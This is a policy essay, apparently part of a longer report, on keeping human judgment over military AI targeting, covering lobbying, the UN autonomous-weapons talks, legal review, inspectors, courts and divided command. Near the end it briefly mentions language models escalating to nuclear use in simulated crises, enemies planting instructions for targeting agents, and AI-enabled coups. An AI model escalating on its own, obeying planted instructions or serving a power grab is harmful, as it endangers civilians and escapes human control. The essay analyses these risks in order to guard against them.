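Public First Action has a closer connection to the defence bill than its rival does. Brad Carson, one of its leaders, is also president of Americans for Responsible Innovation, which wrote to both armed services committees in June asking them to put human judgment into law (ARI, 2026). Anthropic would benefit if Congress adopted limits like those it had defended against the Pentagon. None of this makes the proposal a bad one, but concerns about Palantir's money also apply to Anthropic's.

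### Officials who become suppliers, and suppliers who become officials

The Government Accountability Office found that 14 of the Pentagon's largest contractors employed about 1,700 of its former senior and acquisition officials in 2019. Many have skills that contractors legitimately need. The concern is that officials who hope for such jobs may avoid offending a future employer, and that former officials can reach old colleagues more easily than outsiders.

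Mike Gallagher, a Wisconsin Republican, chaired the House subcommittee that handles military technology until he left Congress in April 2024. That August he joined Palantir to lead its defence business. In 2026 the same subcommittee wrote the House provision that would extend Pentagon policy to software like Palantir's Maven. If Palantir hoped to keep Maven outside those rules, Gallagher's connections did not achieve that, at least at this stage.

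People also move from industry into government. Michael Obadal left Anduril in 2025 to become under secretary of the Army, the service's second-highest civilian post. Responsible Statecraft describes Emil Michael, who led the Pentagon's negotiations with Anthropic, as having "close ties to defense contractors". Those ties could explain his impatience with Anthropic's limits, but so could a sincere belief that the military should decide how to use what it buys.

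Some technology executives now also serve in the military. In June 2025 the Army Reserve commissioned four of them as part-time lieutenant colonels in a new unit called Detachment 201. They were Shyam Sankar of Palantir, Andrew Bosworth of Meta, Kevin Weil of OpenAI and Bob McGrew, a former OpenAI research chief who advised the start-up Thinking Machines Lab. The Army wanted their advice on adopting technology and promised to keep them away from decisions about their employers' business.

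Three days later, the Pentagon announced a contract with OpenAI worth up to $200 million. Officials must have started work on it well before the ceremony, despite the suspicious timing. A month later Anthropic, which had nobody in the detachment, received a contract with the same ceiling. A more realistic worry is that officers who advise the Army to adopt AI faster will influence its general priorities, even if they keep their promise to stay out of particular contracts.

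Congress created an earlier version of this problem in 2018, when it set up the National Security Commission on Artificial Intelligence, chaired by Eric Schmidt, a former chief executive of Google. Its 15 members included executives from Amazon, Google, Microsoft and Oracle, all of which sold or hoped to sell cloud computing to the government. The commission met largely in private until EPIC, a privacy group, won a court ruling that it had to follow open-meeting rules. CNBC reported in 2022 that Schmidt had invested in AI start-ups while chairman without publicly disclosing it. His spokesperson said he had complied with the rules.

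In 2021 the commission recommended a large increase in federal spending on AI and opposed a global ban on autonomous weapons. The extra spending could clearly benefit members' companies. The opposition to a ban is harder to attribute to their financial interests, because the American government had opposed one before the commission existed. The commission also said that only people should authorise the use of nuclear weapons, a limit that did not benefit its members financially.

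### What would prove that lobbying changed a decision

Money and contacts bring access. In an experiment published in 2016, the political scientists Joshua Kalla and David Broockman arranged for an advocacy group to ask 191 congressional offices for meetings. The group told some offices that the people attending were donors and told others only that they were constituents. Senior officials were three to four times as likely to attend when they expected donors. The experiment did not measure whether anyone changed a vote afterwards.

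A correlation between lobbying and favorable decisions is weaker evidence of influence than it appears. Palantir lobbied heavily and its military contracts grew, but that growth may also reflect commanders finding its software useful. Companies tend to lobby legislators who already agree with them, so a legislator who votes a company's way after a meeting may have done so without it.

Proving that lobbying changed a provision would require its wording before and after the lobbying, a record of who asked for the change, and a good reason to think legislators would not have made it anyway. The first two are sometimes available. In 2013 The New York Times reported that more than 70 of the 85 lines in a House bill on financial derivatives reflected recommendations from Citigroup, including two paragraphs copied almost word for word. But some members may have supported the change without the bank's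 lobbying.

No public case involving military or surveillance AI appears to meet this standard. ARI, which supports oversight, comes closest to an admission in its review of the 2026 act, where it says it "helped ensure" that section 1533, on assessing AI models, survived the final negotiations. That may be true, but advocacy groups like to take credit, and a committee member might have protected the section without being asked.

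A dispute about repairs gives more reason for suspicion. In 2025 both chambers' defence bills contained measures to help the armed forces repair equipment without depending on the manufacturer. Contractors lobbied against them, and negotiators left them out of the final act. The negotiators worked in private, so outsiders can't tell whether the lobbying was decisive. The same secrecy would hide a successful attempt to weaken the rules on human judgment, so the lack of a proven case is only slightly reassuring.

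The industry's best defense of its lobbying is that legislators need its expertise. Companies know how their models fail, and a rule written without that knowledge might require something impossible or miss the real danger. Congress became more dependent on companies in 1995, when it closed its Office of Technology Assessment. The Government Accountability Office has since taken on some of that work, and university researchers and former operators can provide more expertise. Congress can also hear from companies without relying on private meetings. If committees published the wording that each company and campaign group proposed, anyone could compare it with the final text.

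## Proposals for a treaty, independent inspectors and judges

An act of Congress would bind only the United States. Other states have spent more than ten years discussing an international agreement on autonomous weapons. Lawyers and researchers have proposed additional overseers, including national inspectors and judges. The proposals differ mainly in when someone could stop a strike and what that person would know.

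### The UN talks on autonomous weapons

The talks take place in Geneva under the Convention on Certain Conventional Weapons (CCW), a 1980 treaty that restricts weapons such as mines and blinding lasers. Its 128 member states decide by consensus, so any one of them can block an agreement. In 2023 they asked a group of government experts to draw up "a set of elements of an instrument", without deciding whether the instrument would be legally binding.

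The group worked from a draft that its Dutch chair revised after each session. The December 2025 version, the GGE on LAWS's *Rolling text* (2025), called for "context-appropriate human judgement and control". It suggested limiting a weapon's targets, area, operating time and number of attacks, and ensuring that someone could deactivate it. It also said that states should prevent automation bias "as much as possible", but named no measures for doing so. A state might have satisfied this provision with a short training course, even if the course didn't help officers catch more errors.

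Pakistan explained the difference between human judgment and human control, according to *‘인간 통제’ 문턱 낮아진 AI 무기, 재앙 되나* (2026), an article in the South Korean weekly Hankyoreh 21. Judgment means deciding whether a target is lawful, whether the expected civilian harm is excessive and whether the attacker has taken feasible precautions. Control means being able to act on those decisions by starting, changing or stopping the attack. An officer with judgment but no control could recognise a school on the screen but be unable to call off the missile.

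The experts adopted their final report on 4 September 2026, after removing much of the detail. The phrase "human judgement and control" became "control and human judgment", and critics feared the new wording would let a machine exercise the control. Human Rights Watch (2026) had wanted "human" to modify both nouns. According to a United Nations transcript, Greece also preferred the old order but accepted the new one because the text made clear that people exercise the control.

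Hankyoreh 21 compared the report with the chair's draft from June and found that these clauses, among others, had gone:

- States must be able to predict, trace and explain how a weapon behaves.
- Nobody may use a weapon whose effects they cannot anticipate and limit as the law of war requires.
- A weapon may not substantially change its targets or mission without a person's approval.
- States should limit how many attacks a weapon can make on its own.
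- States should review changes to a weapon's targeting functions.

Some of the objections were reasonable. Turkey said nobody could expect absolute predictability from a system that learns, though Pakistan replied that nobody had asked for it. Israel argued that the law requires a reasonable effort to assess harm using the information available before an attack, not advance knowledge of a weapon's effects. The United States said the clause on effects repeated another clause requiring states to use these weapons lawfully. But a general duty to obey the law gives a weapons tester nothing specific to check. Austria pointed out that the clause had been in the draft for a long time without anyone objecting.

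The Washington Post reported that American and Russian diplomats had many of the safeguards removed on the last day, including human review of AI-identified targets before a strike. Tan (2026), summarizing the report for the Chinese news agency Xinhua in *美俄被曝在联合国管控AI武器谈判中弱化安全条款*, adds that each country brought about ten lawyers to a closed meeting and that smaller delegations could not keep up with the edits. IANS's *US, Russia weaken UN killer-AI safeguards* (2026) gives the same account of the clause on human review, but it also relies on the Post.

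#### What the main states wanted

Russia told a preparatory meeting a week later that it saw no convincing case for new restrictions. It called human control important but wanted each state to decide how to exercise it, according to a transcript of the United Nations' *Seventh Review Conference of the High Contracting Parties*. Russia also argued that autonomous weapons could reduce harm to civilians. The United States preferred voluntary norms. China supported developing the rules further but asked only for a mandate that everyone could accept. Britain's priority was to preserve the consensus.

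Austria was one of seven states, including Brazil and Mexico, that led the push for a binding protocol. It wanted negotiations and said that another round of discussion would settle nothing. By September 2025, 42 states had said they were ready to negotiate from the draft, and a year later over 70 had, according to Automated Decision Research's *Over 70 states now support elements work at CCW GGE* (2026). Human Rights Watch judged in *UN Talks on Killer Robots ends with Calls for Negotiations Growing* (2026) that even the weakened report was a sufficient basis for negotiations.

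#### The November 2026 review conference

The decision fell to a five-day conference that opened on 16 November. Løvold (2026), *Russia and the United States block legal rules on AI weapons*, gives the most detailed account available, though Løvold favours a treaty. Early in the week, a clear majority backed negotiating a binding protocol by 2028. By Friday afternoon this had become a "framework protocol", a term nobody seemed able to explain. At about two o'clock on Saturday morning, the proposal was to "negotiate, by consensus, an instrument, including prohibitions and restrictions". Russia reportedly objected to "negotiate" and to "prohibitions and restrictions". By 3:30 the states had dropped both and agreed to "elaborate" an instrument instead.

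The experts will therefore work for two more years, in 2027 and 2028, and states will decide afterwards whether the result is binding. *UN arms conference falls short of treaty mandate on autonomous weapons* (Jurist, 2026) reports that Switzerland, which presided, called this a "significant step forward". The ICRC (2026), the Red Cross body that promotes the law of war, regretted the lack of a clear and immediate mandate to negotiate. The campaign group Stop Killer Robots counted 98 states in favour of a binding agreement or open to negotiating one, including some uncommitted governments.

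The loss of the word "negotiate" probably matters less than the consensus rule. Even with a mandate to negotiate, Russia or the United States could have blocked the protocol at the end.

Supporters could negotiate a treaty outside the CCW, as they did for landmines in 1997 and cluster bombs in 2008. The UN General Assembly decides by majority vote, and in December 2024 it passed a resolution on autonomous weapons by 166 votes to three. But a treaty binds only the states that join it, and the United States, Russia and China never joined the landmine treaty. Members can also leave when they feel threatened, and in 2025 Estonia, Finland, Latvia, Lithuania and Poland gave notice that they would withdraw from the landmine treaty. A treaty without the main military powers might still discourage suppliers and put pressure on allies, but it would not govern the American and Israeli operations in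 Iran and Gaza.

### Why decision-support systems are mostly outside the talks

The September report describes a lethal autonomous weapon system as a combination of weapons and other components that can identify, select and engage a target "without intervention by a human being operating the system". The armies that use Lavender and Maven say a person makes the decision, in which case neither system fits this description.

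According to an automatic United Nations transcript, the chair explained before the report's adoption that the definition depends on what a system can do, whatever its designers intended. On that reading, it covers a Patriot battery that can fire by itself, even if the crew has set it to wait for approval. However, the definition appears to exclude attacks on a "specific group of targets" that personnel have chosen themselves, so a system might escape it with only nominal human approval, as with the Pentagon's exemption for semi-autonomous weapons.

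The boundary is less clear when armies connect many systems. In EJIL: Talk!'s *Characterizing Lethal Autonomous Weapon Systems* (2026), the lawyer Aurel Sari notes that earlier drafts required the components to be "functionally integrated", but the final text requires only that they operate together. A sensor, an analysis program and a missile launcher might therefore form an autonomous weapon for one attack and not for the next. Sari thinks even software that could contribute to such an attack might need a legal review, although it is unclear whether governments intended this.

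Governments discuss other kinds of military AI in separate forums. *AI in the Military Domain* (Vestner and Cleobury, 2026) describes a new UN forum on the subject. At a summit in Spain in February 2026, 35 of the 85 countries present endorsed a voluntary declaration on military AI, but the United States and China did not.

### What a treaty could verify

Inspectors can count missiles, but they can't tell from the outside whether a drone needs a person's approval to fire, because that may depend on a setting that someone can change in seconds. Few armies would let a rival inspect their code, and one that did could install another version after the inspectors left.

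In 2013, the physicists Mark Gubrud and Jürgen Altmann proposed checking records of attacks. For each attack, the military would store a file containing the sensor data, the identity of the person responsible and that person's commands. It would then calculate a *hash* of the file, a short string of characters that changes if anyone alters the file, and send only the hash to an international body. If someone later questioned the attack, the state would have to produce a file that matched the hash. Until then the body would learn nothing secret, and the state could not alter the record without being detected.

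A matching hash would prove that the file was unchanged, but not that it was accurate to begin with. A state could also leave out attacks, though a known strike without a hash would itself be evidence of a violation. Even an accurate file might show only that an officer pressed a button after 20 seconds. That would prove to anyone allowed to read the file that the approval was nominal, but a treaty that required only human approval would not forbid nominal approval.

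### Legal review of new weapons

Article 36 of Additional Protocol I, adopted in 1977, requires states to determine whether using a new weapon would break international law "in some or all circumstances". The ICRC has published a guide to these reviews and wants every state to carry them out. States that oppose new rules often argue that such reviews, together with existing law, are enough. A military lawyer who finds a weapon unlawful can stop it years before it would be used in a strike.

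More than 170 states belong to the protocol, but only a minority are known to have a formal review procedure, and those that do don't have to publish the results. The United States, Israel and Turkey are not members, although American policy requires similar reviews. Klaudia Klonowska, a legal scholar, has argued that states should also review decision-support systems, since these can shape an attack as much as the weapon does. That would be useful, and governments could do it without waiting for the CCW.

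The best objection to the review is that it tests software for the wrong thing. A lawyer examines whether a weapon *can* comply with the law in its expected use, and almost any targeting program can if officers check its suggestions properly. The law doesn't set a maximum error rate. The lawyer would have to assume a score threshold, a number of reviewers and a time for each target, and a commander can change all three the following week. The clause on reviewing modifications would have helped, but it was among the clauses the experts removed in September.

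### An independent inspectorate

In 2024, Faiza Patel of the Brennan Center and Patrick Toomey of the ACLU proposed an independent overseer for national-security AI, modeled on the American privacy board but with a wider remit. For targeting, this would mean inspectors outside the chain of command who could read strike logs without asking the commander. The logs would need to record the machine's recommendation, the date of each piece of intelligence, the settings in use and the time of each approval.

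Germany has a partial precedent. Its parliament elects a commissioner for the armed forces, who can demand files from the defence ministry and visit any unit without notice. The commissioner can't give orders and mostly deals with the treatment of soldiers. An AI inspectorate could have stronger powers. For example, it could suspend a targeting system, much as aviation regulators can ground a type of aircraft.

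Inspectors could examine a random sample of strikes instead of every one. Suppose a campaign includes 13,000 strikes and 2% of them (an invented figure) hit the wrong kind of target. In a sample of 300, inspectors would expect to find about six such errors, and the chance of finding none would be 0.98³⁰⁰, or about 0.2%. If each case took one inspector a day, five inspectors would finish in about three months. They would also need evidence from the ground about whom the strikes had killed.

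Officers might object that if inspectors could read their notes, they might write less down, or hesitate when a delay could get people killed. Air accident investigators have reduced a similar problem by keeping safety inquiries separate from decisions about blame. That separation would be harder to maintain for strikes, since some errors may be crimes. A government can also disable an inspectorate by dismissing its members, as Trump did with the privacy board, so inspectors would need legal protection from removal and the right to report directly to the legislature.

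### Judges before or after a strike

In February 2013, Senator Angus King suggested a court, like the one that oversees surveillance, to approve or reject the targeted killing of American citizens. Robert Gates, a former defense secretary, also favoured some review by judges. Under such a scheme, the military would submit its evidence in secret, and no strike could go ahead without a judge's consent. Unlike a junior officer, the judge would have a secure job that doesn't depend on the number of targets approved.

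Jeh Johnson, who had recently left his post as the Pentagon's top lawyer, replied a month later that judges would not want to issue death warrants in secret with only the government present. He also doubted that a court could assess questions whose answers change by the hour, such as whether capture is possible. A court would also be too slow for a large number of targets. If 11 judges, as many as the surveillance court has, each spent half an hour on a file and worked eight hours a day, they could decide 176 cases a day, fewer than a fifth of the targets on the first day of the Iran war. Prior approval is therefore realistic for a short list of named people whom an agency has watched for weeks, but not for a large air campaign.

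Stephen Vladeck, a law professor, proposed that Congress let victims or their families sue after a strike instead. A judge would then have time, hear evidence from both sides and know the result of the strike. Israel's Supreme Court also chose review after the fact in 2006, when it required an independent investigation of each targeted killing of a civilian believed to be taking part in hostilities.

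The main difficulty is getting such a case heard. In 2014 an American judge dismissed a lawsuit over drone strikes in Yemen that had killed three American citizens, one of them aged 16, because she would not allow claims for damages against officials in that setting. Foreign victims usually have even less chance. Courts have sometimes ruled on whether an attack was lawful, however. In November 2022 a court in The Hague ruled that Dutch forces had unlawfully bombed a walled compound in Afghanistan in 2007, because the government had not shown that it had enough information to treat the compound as a military target.

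That ruling came 15 years after the bombing, but it shows how the prospect of review could affect officers before they act. If a state loses its case when it can't produce its reasons, commanders have a motive to record them. With automated targeting, the state would also have to keep the software version, the data and the settings.

### Dividing command of automated forces

The proposals described so far would protect people from mistaken or unlawful strikes. In *AI-Enabled Coups*, a 2025 report for the research organisation Forethought, Tom Davidson, Lukas Finnveden and Rose Hadshar warn of a different danger, which is that armed machines that obey one person could help a leader seize power. Leaders attempting this have needed soldiers to obey them, and soldiers sometimes refuse. During the attempted Soviet coup of August 1991, for instance, elite troops would not storm the Russian parliament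 building.

Davidson and colleagues recommend that no single person direct enough military AI systems to stage a coup. They also want governments to buy such systems from several suppliers and train the systems to refuse unlawful orders. An official holding a second key could stop a deployment before it began, based on its size, location and purpose.

Dividing authority among keyholders makes misuse harder, but it can also delay a legitimate defence. The table illustrates this with invented figures. Each keyholder, acting independently, has a 10% chance of agreeing to an improper order and a 10% chance of being unreachable in an emergency.

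| Keys needed | Improper order succeeds | Proper order fails |
| --- | --- | --- |
| 1 of 1 | 10% | 10% |
| 2 of 2 | 1% | 19% |
| 2 of 3 | 2.8% | 2.8% |

Requiring any two of three keyholders to agree does better than a single commander on both counts. But the benefit disappears if one president appoints all three and can dismiss them at will. In the United States, giving an official a veto over the president's military orders would also face a serious constitutional objection, because the president is commander in chief. Existing nuclear procedures don't resolve this objection, because although two officers must act together to launch a missile from a silo, the president alone can give the order.

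Dividing control of forces may be easier to defend than dividing control of each decision. American governors already command their states' National Guard units unless the president calls those units into federal service. Separate services could hold separate drone fleets, with no shared master account. The planned Autonomous Warfare Command might concentrate more of these forces in one organisation, depending on the powers it receives. Dividing forces would do little to protect a family from being wrongly targeted in an ordinary air strike, because such a strike requires only a few weapons.

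### Making the human decision earlier

Several scholars of military targeting argue that control does not depend on a person approving each attack. Merel Ekelhof argued in 2019 that people exercise control throughout the targeting process, when they set objectives, choose weapons, estimate civilian harm and write rules of engagement. A ship's crew may fire a cruise missile at a bridge they never see, but planners have already made the important decisions, with hours or days to check them.

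In a joint 2020 report, SIPRI and the ICRC described how people could control autonomous weapons in advance. They could restrict the types of target, the area, the duration and the number of attacks, keep civilians out with warnings or barriers, and make sure an operator can intervene. Since 2021 the ICRC has also called for a ban on autonomous weapons that target people and on those whose effects nobody can sufficiently predict.

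The evidence from Gaza supports part of this argument, because the limits commanders set there mattered more than the officers' checks. Deciding in advance also suits missile defence.

But how well a limit on place and time works depends on how well people know the place. The Asser Institute's *"AI Is killing autonomously. Time for new rules"* (2026) describes a swarm of ten drones that killed at least two combatants near Bakhmut in Ukraine about two years ago, probably the first time autonomous drones had killed people. A Ukrainian drone maker said of the selected area, "We just launch it and we know everything will be dead." Choosing the area may be an adequate human decision on a battlefield with no civilians, but not in a town, because civilians move. The institute also describes a Russian drone, steered by an Nvidia chip, that killed three civilians in Zaporizhzhia in July.

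#### The problem of language-model agents

Advance control also depends on people being able to predict roughly what the machine will do. A missile that looks for the radar signal of one type of air-defence battery is easier to predict than an AI agent built on a language model, which plans its own steps, searches databases and gives instructions to other software.

In 2024 Juan-Pablo Rivera and colleagues had five language models play the leaders of imaginary countries in a simulated crisis. All five escalated conflicts in ways that were hard to predict, and in rare cases some chose to use nuclear weapons. These were older commercial models without military training, so the result is weak evidence of how often a current one would escalate. But newer models remain hard to test. Testers can expose a radar-seeking missile to most of the signals it is likely to meet, but they can't do the same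 for an agent that reads free text, because the text can vary endlessly. An enemy could even plant instructions for the agent in a document or a radio message.

Long tasks make small error rates more serious. If an agent gets each step right 99% of the time and one mistake spoils the task, it will complete a 50-step task correctly only about 61% of the time (0.99⁵⁰). Real agents can notice and correct some of their mistakes, so this calculation may be too pessimistic. An agent might also carry an early mistake through every later step and still produce a final recommendation that looks well reasoned.

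This is a good argument against relying on tests alone, but a weaker one against limits that the agent can't change. If a drone carries four missiles and separate software keeps it inside a five-kilometre square, it can make at most four attacks there, however strangely the language model behaves. Such limits cap the damage, but the drone may still choose the wrong targets. They also fail if the agent can extend its own area or give tasks to other drones.

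The experts in Geneva removed two of the clauses most relevant to this problem, one on the number of attacks and one on changes of mission. Turkey still mentioned a paragraph on mission parameters in a statement shortly before the report was adopted, so weaker wording may have survived. Turkey understood that paragraph to allow autonomous functions within limits a person had authorised beforehand.

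Limits on place and time are even less effective for an agent that recommends targets instead of attacking them, since it can produce 1,000 mistaken names for one small town. The useful limits for such an agent define what counts as sufficient evidence and cap how many recommendations the reviewers must handle in a day.

### One strike under each scheme

Suppose that at 9 a.m. a decision-support system recommends bombing a warehouse. It has tracked three trucks that used to visit a rocket depot and now stop at the warehouse every day. Their owner sold them six weeks ago to a charity that hands out flour at the warehouse each afternoon. The charity has entered the address in a register of aid sites, but nobody has linked the register to the targeting software. An officer approves the target within a minute, and the bomb is due to fall at 3 p.m.

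| Scheme | Who could stop the strike | When | What that person would know |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Treaty on autonomous weapons | Probably nobody, because an officer approved the target | – | – |
| Article 36 review, extended to software | A military lawyer who rejects the system or demands changes | Perhaps two years earlier | The design and test results, but nothing about the warehouse |
| Limits set in advance | A commander who requires a check against the register | The rule weeks earlier, the check at 9 a.m. | The addresses of aid sites |
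| Judge's prior approval | The judge | Between 9 a.m. and 3 p.m. | The military's file, including the trucks' history but not their sale |
| Divided command | A second official, if one bomb is enough to need a second key | Before take-off | The size and purpose of the operation |
| Inspectorate | Nobody in time, though inspectors could stop similar strikes | Weeks later | The full log, the sale of the trucks and witnesses' accounts |
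| Lawsuit | Nobody in time | Years later | Evidence from both sides |

The advance rule has the best chance of saving the people in the queue, because it supplies the fact that matters and doesn't depend on anyone becoming suspicious. But somebody has to think of the rule first, and it wouldn't protect an unregistered bakery next door. The people who fire must also be able to see the register. In April 2024, Israeli drone crews killed seven World Central Kitchen aid workers in Gaza, although the charity had coordinated its convoy's route with the military. The army's own inquiry found that the crews had not known the details.

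The judge might decide the bakery case better by asking a question that no rule requires, such as who owns the trucks now. The military would need part of the day to investigate and answer it. A judge with 15 other files to decide that day may not ask, and nothing in the file would prompt the question.

Inspectors would learn the most about a strike, but only after it had happened. If they found that the software had recommended 30 other sites because of vehicles that had since changed hands, they could get those targets suspended. They would need the log within days, and either the power to suspend targets themselves or a commander willing to act on their warning.

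If the trucks are carrying rockets that a crew could fire within four minutes, a judge could not read the file in time, and a second keyholder might not answer the phone. The officer would have only the screen and whatever rules, tests and links to other databases people had set up beforehand.
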